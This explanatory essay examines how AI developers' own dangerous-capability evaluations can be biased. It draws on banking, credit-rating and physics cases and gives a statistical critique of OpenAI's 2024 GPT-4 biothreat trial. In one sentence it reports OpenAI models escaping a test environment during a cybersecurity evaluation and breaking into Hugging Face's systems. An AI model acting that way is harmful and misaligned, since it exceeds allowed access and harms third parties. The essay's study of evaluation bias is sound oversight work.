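# Bias in AI developers' own estimates of dangerous capabilities

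## What is being estimated, and where judgement enters

The companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their new models for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks, or automating AI research. Each company runs many of these tests itself and draws its own conclusions about safety. It publishes the results and conclusions in a system card, the report that accompanies a model.

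Each developer also writes its own rules for this work, in a published policy called a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, covers the policies of 12 developers. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. The developer therefore has to estimate the capability, compare the estimate with the threshold, and act if the model has reached it. California, New York and the European Union have based laws on these frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

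A lot can hang on one estimate. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) there are two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, OpenAI commits itself to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. (The company was rewriting this document by August 2026, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

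### Why developers measure something else

Nobody can measure most of these abilities directly. To find out whether a model lets novices build a biological weapon, a researcher would have to give them the model, a laboratory and the pathogens, and see whether they succeed. A realistic test of whether a model can help attack a power grid would require attacking one. To measure how much automated AI research speeds up a company, a researcher would need to know how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe.

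Even partly realistic tests carry risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot and should not perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

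Developers cannot measure the danger itself, so they infer it from proxies, which are results they can measure. Two proxies for the same danger can lead to different conclusions. CSIS describes two studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. In one, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. A developer would report a large effect or no detectable effect, depending on which study it relied on.

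### From threat model to decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual workflow, in which developers identify the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. Each stage involves further decisions, which are easier to see by following a single estimate from start to finish, such as how useful a model would be to someone trying to make biological weapons.

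The developer begins with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm and how. In it, the developer chooses which actor to consider and the baseline against which to measure the AI system's help. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold for novel weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that used today's rival models as its baseline would find less uplift from the same system.

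The next judgement is which proxy task to use. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from ideation to release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Someone has to decide which stages to test, how hard to make the questions, and whether answering in writing is close enough to the practical skill.

Elicitation is the effort a developer makes, through tools, prompts, retries and training, to get a model's best performance in a test. The developer has to choose when to stop. OpenAI aims to use its highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. It still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. Later results can be much higher. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a 2024 case in which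 one model's success rate at exploiting a class of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% once another team built better tools around it.

Scoring turns the model's output into a number. The developer decides whether a half-finished task earns credit, who grades the free-text answers, and what to do with runs in which the model refused or cheated.

The developer then needs a threshold in the same units as the score. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are test results that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework used the term "alert threshold" for a similar device. The phrase "meaningful assistance to a novice" doesn't determine whether the threshold should be 60% or 80% on a quiz, so the developer chooses. The developer can also revise the verbal definition. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list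 updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel weapons since the previous report. Such a revision may be an improvement, but it is made by the developer being assessed.

Developers have the most freedom when they interpret the results. OpenAI bases its finding on the scores and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind (2025) also describes "holistic assessments". Anthropic goes further, conceding that it cannot yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

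Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research combines exact arithmetic with loose judgement. One way to meet it is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold one. But the company need only "observe or expect" the doubling and find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated one day earlier, it judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about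 where the company's research is heading.

The last step is the decision. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones, on conditions that include a public acknowledgement. Outside readers have noted how much of this process happens inside the companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from 2025, notes that the document does not detail the capability tests. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's 2026 update, finds that the company still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

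### The logic of ruling out

Developers often use a proxy task as a rule-out test: if the model fails it, they conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart state that this works only if success at the proxy is necessary for causing the harm. For example, a model's inability to write new exploit code would rule out a break-in if every break-in required such code, but attackers can also get in with stolen passwords. The conclusion is also unsound if the tester gives up too early, because the model might have passed with more effort from the tester.

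Failing a necessary step shows that a model cannot complete the whole task, but passing that step does not show that it can. As models improve, rule-out tests become saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to separate safe from dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic (2026) reported in its post on version 3.0 of its policy that this had happened in biology, leaving it in what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either.

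What a developer does in that zone depends on where it puts the burden of proof. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with a forthcoming model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level and treated that as enough reason to act. A developer that waited for positive proof of danger could carry on as before with the same scores.

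### Error, bias and dishonesty

An estimate may be too low by chance, because the test had few questions or the model happened to perform worse than usual. Random error of this kind makes some estimates too high and others too low, and more testing reduces it.

Directional bias is error that tends to go in one direction. More testing of the same kind does not remove it, and it can arise even when the testers are honest and do not care what the answer is. For example, a team with two weeks to test a model may leave some tools and prompts untried. Trying them could have raised the model's best score but not lowered it, so limited effort pushes the estimate down. Other unintentional errors push it up, such as when a model has seen the test answers during training.

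In motivated reasoning, the estimator sincerely wants the right answer but prefers one outcome, and so demands stronger evidence for the unwelcome one, usually without noticing. In deliberate misreporting, the estimator publishes an estimate they do not believe. An outsider who sees only the published figure cannot tell these cases apart.

One-sided checking is the simplest way for a preference to bias an estimate. A team that gets an alarming result suspects a mistake and rechecks the test, but it accepts a reassuring result without rechecking. Each recheck may be careful and correct, but the results as a whole are still skewed, because the team removes errors that inflated scores and leaves those that deflated them.

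The size of the effect can be calculated for a model whose true ability is exactly at the threshold. Each test is unbiased and honestly run, but noise puts the result above the threshold half the time. A developer that accepts the first result clears the model 50% of the time. A developer that repeats the test whenever the result is high, and replaces the original result with the new one, clears it 75% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Allowing a second repeat raises this to 87.5%.

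OpenAI's framework allows this pattern. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the scores are higher, the group can order a "deep dive", a more expensive investigation. It may also order one after low scores, but it doesn't have to. This has a sensible rationale, since expensive studies should go where the danger seems greatest. A second look does not always favour the developer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company ran more evaluations after its August finding on Astra and concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

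### Five defensible choices

A discretionary adjustment is a choice about data, scoring, thresholds or interpretation that the rules leave to the estimator and that changes the result. Single adjustments are often small, but they can add up, as an invented example illustrates.

A developer decides that 40 successes in 100 simulated break-ins would signal danger, then has a model attempt all 100. On the first count, the model succeeds at 60. The team then makes five decisions, each of which lowers the previous figure by 15%.

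| Decision | Reason | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the most expensive tools | Few attackers would pay for them | 51.0 |
| Drop tasks with solutions online | The model may have memorised them | 43.4 |
| Give no credit for partial success | Half an attack does little damage | 36.8 |
| Discard runs that used a flaw in the simulation | Real networks lack that flaw | 31.3 |
| Discount for missing human defenders | Real networks have them | 26.6 |

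The final figure is 0.85^5, or about 44%, of the original, and the model fell below the threshold at the third decision. A reviewer might accept every decision, but the opposite of each is also defensible. Governments pay for expensive tools, attackers can look up solutions too, a partial break-in gives the next attacker a foothold, hackers routinely find unplanned flaws, and many real networks have no one monitoring them.

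Now let each decision either multiply the score by 0.85 or divide it by 0.85. If a coin settled each one, four or five of them would go downward in 19% of cases, and only then would the score end below 40. If the team leans toward the lower option 80% of the time, that happens in 74% of cases. The lean need not be conscious. The arithmetic works upward as well: five choices that each add 15% double an estimate. (Real adjustments overlap, since the memorised tasks may be the same ones on which the model used the flaw, so the true compounding would usually be weaker than this.)

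### Which way the incentives push

The reasons to prefer a low estimate are mostly about time and money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Development of Astra slowed because OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, a delay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

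The same incentive can also arise from good motives. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it also gives a conscientious employee a reason to hope that the threshold is still some way off, and this kind of hope encourages motivated reasoning.

Developers can also benefit from high estimates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to vetted customers in November 2026 with a "Critical" rating. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the company's claims about the model, including working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Customers want the same ability that makes the model dangerous. Investors may read a claim of accelerating research as a promise of growth. But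 a company that sells shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of salesmanship. Political attention is another motive. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that its models were crossing thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act.

Developers' commercial incentive to estimate high or low probably differs by subject. Hardly any customer will pay for help with biological weapons, so in biology the incentive is to estimate low. In cybersecurity and AI research it could go either way, and it may change between when a developer seeks permission to release a model and when it starts selling it.

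### What would count as evidence of bias

Wide discretion and a strong incentive leave room for bias, but they do not show that any particular estimate is biased, because an honest developer has the same discretion and incentive as a dishonest one.

In some fields outsiders can check for bias by waiting, as when they compare a bank's own risk model with the bank's later losses. Estimates of dangerous capabilities can seldom be compared with outcomes in this way, so the evidence has to come from patterns. One is the direction of later corrections. If errors were random, the chance that at least nine of ten corrections would raise the original estimate would be about 1%. Another is many results just below a threshold and few just above it. Records of which results a team re-examined would expose one-sided checking directly. So would comparing the choices a team fixed before testing with those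 it made after seeing the scores, or having people with no stake in the answer rescore the same raw data.

Most of these signs would show the direction of the bias but not the motive. Corrections tend to go upward whenever elicitation improves, even if everyone involved was indifferent to the result. Better evidence of motive would be that one developer's estimates, made with similar methods, are too low when a high figure would delay a release and too high when it would help sell one.

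## Self-reported estimates in banking, credit ratings and physics

Banking allows the comparison that would best show whether a motive biases estimates. The same bank estimates the same kind of risk for many borrowers, and it gains financially from a low estimate in some cases but not in others. The borrowers' later defaults show which estimates were right.

In bank regulation, capital is the funding from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators set a minimum because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue encourage banks to take too much risk. Banks would rather hold less, since earning the same profit on less shareholder money raises the rate of return, and listed banks often tie managers' pay to that rate.

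Under Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, an unsecured loan to any ordinary company required the same capital, €8 for every €100 lent. Critics objected that this rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers, who paid more interest for the same capital. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, therefore let banks either keep a flat requirement for most company loans or use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default over the next year. A formula then turned the estimate into a capital requirement. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering an already low estimate saves a lot of capital.

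### German banks and their borrowers

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the change in Germany, where the central bank keeps a register of all large loans. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data chose the model-based approach, but they made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved these banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, over up to five years. During the transition, a single bank's estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans, while for others the bank reported an estimate but the flat rule still applied.

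From 2008 to 2012, the average estimated probability of default was 1.8% for loans where the estimate determined capital requirements and 2.6% for loans where it did not. Yet the first group defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the second. The estimates that determined capital requirements were too low in all five years, through a recession and a recovery. The others were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that.

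The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed in the same year from two of these banks, one on each side of the transition. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, since it depends on the company, not the loan. The bank whose required capital depended on its estimate put the probability 22% to 29% lower. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the required capital from 5.19% of the unsecured amount to between 5.85% and 6.09%.

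The averages don't show how uneven the errors were. Behn and colleagues sorted the 237,985 model-based loans into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate, then calculated how much capital the formula would have required if the banks had entered the actual default rates.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual default rate, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimates | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
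|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Random error could produce part of this pattern, because sorting loans by the estimate tends to put accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But it also tends to put accidental overestimates in the highest group, and the banks' figures were below the actual default rate there too. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of the loans, 76% more than the rules required. The loans that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of this.

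Banks with a stronger incentive to underestimate risk also tended to do so more. For the same company in the same year, banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities than well-capitalised ones, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. In the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks, the underestimation disappeared and even reversed. Underestimation was worse under the advanced version of the rules, which let banks estimate more of the formula's inputs themselves.

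The banks charged higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that the people setting prices saw risks that the models' estimates did not reflect. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates from repayment records, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank may also charge more because the borrower cannot get a loan elsewhere.

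Banks also do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. But by 2010, banks' estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans granted in the year after the reform than for loans granted in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's managers, once doing so increased the capital they had to hold. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, but a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate the risk of every one.

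### Different banks, the same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared US banks that were lending to the same borrower but differed in how much they stood to gain from a low estimate. They used supervisory data on syndicated loans, which are large loans that several banks share, covering 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. The journal version appeared in 2018 as *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*.

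For every loan in every quarter, Plosser and Santos took the median of the banks' estimates and measured how far each bank's estimate was from it. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of capital ratio. Over whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, and so its capital requirement, by as much as a third.

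The link between low capital and low risk estimates persisted when Plosser and Santos looked only at changes within each bank over time. Lasting differences in caution, which might lead some banks both to hold more capital and to judge their borrowers riskier, therefore can't explain it. The link was also stronger for large loans, where a low estimate reduces required capital by more, and for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. Incompetence would make a bank's estimates inaccurate but wouldn't explain why they are low. A mechanical link would run the other way, since reporting lower risk raises a bank's capital ratio.

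These differences between banks do not show which bank was right about defaults. If all 15 banks had leaned toward low estimates, the median would also have been too low, and the method would have missed the bias they shared.

Much of the disagreement among banks probably had causes other than bias. A Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks that held the same loans found substantial differences in their default estimates, but only a few of the banks were consistently above or consistently below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces such differences to banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives. A wide spread of estimates is therefore poor evidence of bias unless something also predicts whose estimates will be high or low, as capital did in Plosser and Santos's study.

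### A floor under the models

Regulators responded in Basel III, the next revision of the rules, by restricting banks' modelling choices and limiting how far banks could lower their required capital by using their own models. Behn and colleagues say their findings support both measures. The limit is called the output floor. In the version the Basel Committee of bank supervisors agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. Regulators calculate required capital from this total.

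The German figures give a rough idea of a floor's effect. Under the flat rule, an unsecured company loan needs €8 of capital per €100, so a bank that held only such loans would have a floor of €5.80. If all its borrowers came from the safest-looking group in the table, the floor would raise its capital from €1.90 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults justified. With borrowers from the second group, the floor would close about half of the shortfall. With borrowers from the third group, it would not raise capital, because the models already gave €6.70, even though actual defaults justified €9.40.

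A bank can also stay above a floor on the total more easily than a floor on each loan. If half its lending were in the safest-looking group and half in the riskiest, its models would give an average of €7.70. That is well above the floor, even though the average should have been €10.20 based on actual defaults.

The floor hurts banks that estimate honestly. A bank whose borrowers really were safe enough to need only €1.90 of capital would still have to hold three times as much. Once a bank is at the floor, lending to a safer company also doesn't reduce the capital it needs. A riskier borrower pays more interest and requires no extra capital, which was also the objection to Basel I. The bank also has less reason to measure risk carefully, at least for meeting the rules. The regulator accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for a limit on how wrong the estimates can be.

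Plosser and Santos discuss a different remedy, which is to punish misreporting heavily enough that banks are better off telling the truth. When they wrote, banks faced no specified penalty for a model that performed badly. They also warn that a bank that expects to be compared with other banks may report what it thinks they will report rather than what it believes about the borrower.

### When a rating agency overrode its model

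In banking, the bias came from the inputs to banks' models and from how banks built those models. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, a credit rating agency had a good model but departed from it.

The products were collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. The creator of a CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on their income in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after the others have lost everything, so an agency may give the top tranche the highest rating, AAA, even when the underlying loans are mediocre. The maximum size of the AAA tranche depends on how many loans might fail together. The seller wants it to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on AAA debt, and the seller also pays the agency for the rating.

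Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007. They compared the size of the AAA tranche that a leading agency's main model would have allowed with the size the agency approved. The agency frequently made adjustments that enlarged the tranche. In a working version of the paper, Griffin and Tang reported that the average AAA tranche was 12.1% larger than the model implied.

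An agency could have good reasons to adjust its model's results. An experienced analyst might correct for things the model leaves out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager. If so, the characteristics of the deals should help explain the adjustments, and the final ratings should prove more accurate than the model's. Griffin and Tang found that the usual explanations accounted for little of the adjustments. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranche, as one would expect if the agency had a target size in mind before it ran the model.

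That pattern alone isn't conclusive, because a model that was sometimes too strict by accident would also need the largest corrections where its results were smallest. Accidental strictness is a harder explanation to square with what happened later. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, and the model's direct output proved more accurate than the ratings the agency issued, which means that the agency's judgement made the ratings less informative on average.

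The later downgrades do not show what the analysts were thinking. Some may have been trying to please a client, while others may have assumed that a deal resembling last month's deserved a similar rating.

### Physicists and referees

Physicists are not paid more for finding that a particle is heavy, but Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that they had consistently been overconfident in their measurements. Physicists publish each value with a margin of error, and the true errors were regularly larger than those margins allowed. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were off by more than a margin that should have been exceeded only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share that missed by that much ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

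Physicists can understate their error margins without their estimates being biased in one direction, because they can be overconfident about a figure that is too high or one that is too low. But if teams looked for mistakes only in results that disagreed with the accepted value, their margins would be too narrow and their estimates would be biased toward that value.

Suppose the accepted value is two units too high, and each new measurement is unbiased, with a random error whose standard deviation is one unit. If a team publishes any result within one unit of the accepted value, and otherwise measures once more and publishes whatever it gets, its published value will be 0.24 units too high on average. If it keeps measuring until a result falls within one unit of the accepted value, its published value will be 1.5 units too high on average. Its results will also look very consistent with earlier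 work, so it will probably understate its margin of error. The new value then joins the accepted record, and the next team checks its own results against it.

Self-reported estimates can be biased even without a financial motive or bad faith. Some physicists avoid this bias through blind analysis, in which they settle their methods before they can see the result.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) studied analysts who had just as much freedom but no common answer to aim for. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, they gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to show a red card to players with dark skin. The teams chose different statistical methods and used 21 different combinations of control variables.

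Their estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds, with a median of 31% higher odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

Nobody knows the true figure, so this does not prove that the teams' errors cancelled out. A flaw in the data would have misled all 29 teams in the same way. But the study shows how much choice analysts have in answering an ordinary statistical question. A football association that wanted to report no significant bias among referees could have picked any of nine analyses, all by people with no reason to slant the result.

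### When errors share a direction

All of these estimators had discretion, including the 29 teams whose answers scattered. Discretion alone makes estimates spread out, but they become biased in one direction when most estimators have the same incentive. For banks that incentive was cheaper capital, and for the rating agency it was probably to please a client who wanted a larger AAA tranche. For physicists it may just be the reassurance of agreeing with everyone else.

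Averaging 29 independent results cuts random error to less than a fifth of its size (1/√29), but it does not reduce a bias they all share. A better model does not remove that bias either, as the cases of the German banks and the rating agency show.

The bias was also larger when the estimator had more to gain and when outsiders had no figure to compare with the estimate. Banks with capital to spare, which had less to gain from low estimates, showed little or no underestimation. In the American data, the link between low capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, and German banks underestimated risk less for the few companies with an outside credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low risk where a supervisor could easily have caught the error.

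AI developers work under most of the conditions that biased the banks' estimates: they have wide discretion, a high result is often against their interests, and outsiders have few independent figures to compare with theirs. But the size of the banks' errors is a poor guide to the size of the developers', partly because developers sometimes gain from a high estimate. Rival developers also don't usually assess the same model, whereas banks that share a loan assess the same borrower. The largest difference is feedback. The 45 German banks that adopted the model-based approach had 66,045 lending relationships in 2008 alone, and within a year the central bank's register showed which of those borrowers had defaulted. Most catastrophes that a model could enable will never happen, either because nobody tries or because the safeguards work, so an estimate that was too low can go uncorrected indefinitely.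 Even with feedback, correction would not be guaranteed. German rules required banks to check their models against actual defaults every year and adjust any that did not fit, yet the estimates were still too low for five years in a row.

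## OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) tested whether GPT-4, then the company's leading model, helped people find information on creating biological threats. It concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". People with GPT-4 scored higher than people with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had no effect. No release depended on the trial, because GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, but OpenAI wanted to develop the method into a "tripwire" that would signal when a model called for more caution.

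### The trial

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The students given GPT-4 used the ordinary version, which refuses some dangerous questions, while the biologists given it used a research version that answered them.

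Each participant completed five written research tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release, in a session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks. Its graders, who did not know which participants had GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A 10 for accuracy meant the answer included every key step. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult the participant found it.

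| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Ordinary version | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4, so the table doesn't show that experts benefit more from AI. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards in their version.

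The measured uplift was probably also lower because GPT-4 had no web browsing or data-analysis tools and a few participants with access to the model never used it. The completeness scores may instead overstate the uplift, since a language model writes long answers and people searching the internet don't always write down everything they find. The trial also tested only what people could write, and OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

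OpenAI then ran a one-sided t-test on each outcome, for each task and each group, to check the differences for statistical significance. The test calculates how often chance would produce a gain at least as large as the observed one if GPT-4 made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if that would happen less than 5% of the time. Because it ran many tests, OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. None of the differences was significant under this stricter limit. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and made no correction.

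### False alarms and missed dangers

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 possible tests, but it did not state how many it corrected for. If GPT-4 had no effect on any outcome and the tests were independent, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by 50 lowers it to 0.1% for each test and reduces the chance of any false positive to about 5%.

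Correcting for multiple tests is sensible when a drug company measures 50 outcomes in the hope that one will show that its drug works. The default assumption is that the drug is useless, and the correction makes it harder for a lucky result to overturn that. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the default assumption is that the model is safe. The correction reduces false alarms, which may take some of the developer's time and money, but it increases missed effects, which lead the developer to treat a dangerous model as safe. With 25 people in each arm, a single test that would detect a real effect 80% of the time without correction would detect it only 24% of the time after a correction for 50 tests.

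Even without a correction, "not significant" means only that the trial could not distinguish the result from chance. The model may have no effect, or the trial may have had too few participants to detect one. A trial with three people in each arm would give a non-significant result for almost any model, so a developer that treats such a result as a pass benefits from running a small trial.

### What the trial could have detected

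OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only "very large effect sizes". The smallest effect the trial could detect can be estimated from the group sizes and the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person.

With 25 people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/25) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations. The true difference must be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.71 standard deviations, for one uncorrected test to have the usual target of an 80% chance of detecting it. Correcting for 50 tests raises the required difference to 4.1 standard errors, or 1.17 standard deviations.

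OpenAI's footnote makes it possible to convert these figures into points. If the experts' gain of 0.88 was significant without a correction, it was at least 1.68 standard errors, so the standard deviation of their average scores was at most about 1.9 points. (The footnote does not specify a group. This calculation assumes it meant the experts, whose gain was larger.)

| Significance rule | Smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection, in standard deviations | In points on the 10-point scale |
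|---|---|---|
| One test, no correction | 0.71 | up to 1.3 |
| Corrected for 25 tests | 1.10 | up to 2.0 |
| Corrected for 50 tests | 1.17 | up to 2.2 |

The corrected figures must also be above 0.88, because a gain of 0.88 failed the corrected test. The trial could therefore have reliably detected a benefit to experts only if GPT-4 had helped them more than it appeared to, perhaps more than twice as much. For individual tasks, the gain would probably have had to be larger still, because scores on one task vary more than averages over five. The students' gain of 0.25 was too small to detect reliably under any of these rules, unless their scores were unusually similar.

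### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the results should worry people more than OpenAI's summary suggested. He objected mainly to the Bonferroni correction. Researchers use it, he wrote, to guard against "fishing expeditions", in which someone tries many comparisons without a prior hypothesis and reports whichever one looks significant. Marcus argued that OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. He guessed that the error was inadvertent and called it the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until a weak result looks significant. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also described the correction as the main target of public criticism of the trial.

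Marcus was right that the question called for one main test, but researchers have to choose that test before they see the data. Choosing total accuracy afterwards because it was statistically significant would also bias the analysis, this time toward an alarming result. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, it could have tested experts and students separately and corrected for only two tests.

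Some of his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more of the better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task.

OpenAI had also counted how many participants scored at least 8 for accuracy, its chosen threshold for increased concern, and again found no significant difference. Marcus highlighted the formulation task, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference is based on only five people. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of the five would still be in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time by chance.

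His criticism that the threshold was arbitrary was stronger, because nobody knows how a score of 8 in a short written exercise relates to what a group could do with months of trial and error. He also complained that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, but OpenAI named the t-test in the report's appendix, along with a second test that gave the same result.

OpenAI had made some of the same points itself. It wrote that standard statistical methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas in tests of model risk, false negatives are "potentially much more costly". Although none of its results were significant, it took them to indicate that the research version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. It also disclosed that the result depended on the correction, and it released data from the trial. OpenAI applied a standard scientific rule in the usual way, which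 in this case favoured the reassuring conclusion, and none of this suggests that it was trying to hide a danger.

Many readers missed these qualifications. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, though its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. A newsletter item, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, said the model posed "negligible additional risk". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a research review from December 2024, listed the trial's result as "no statistically significant uplift", which is accurate but leaves out the size of the gain.

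### A test suited to a safety question

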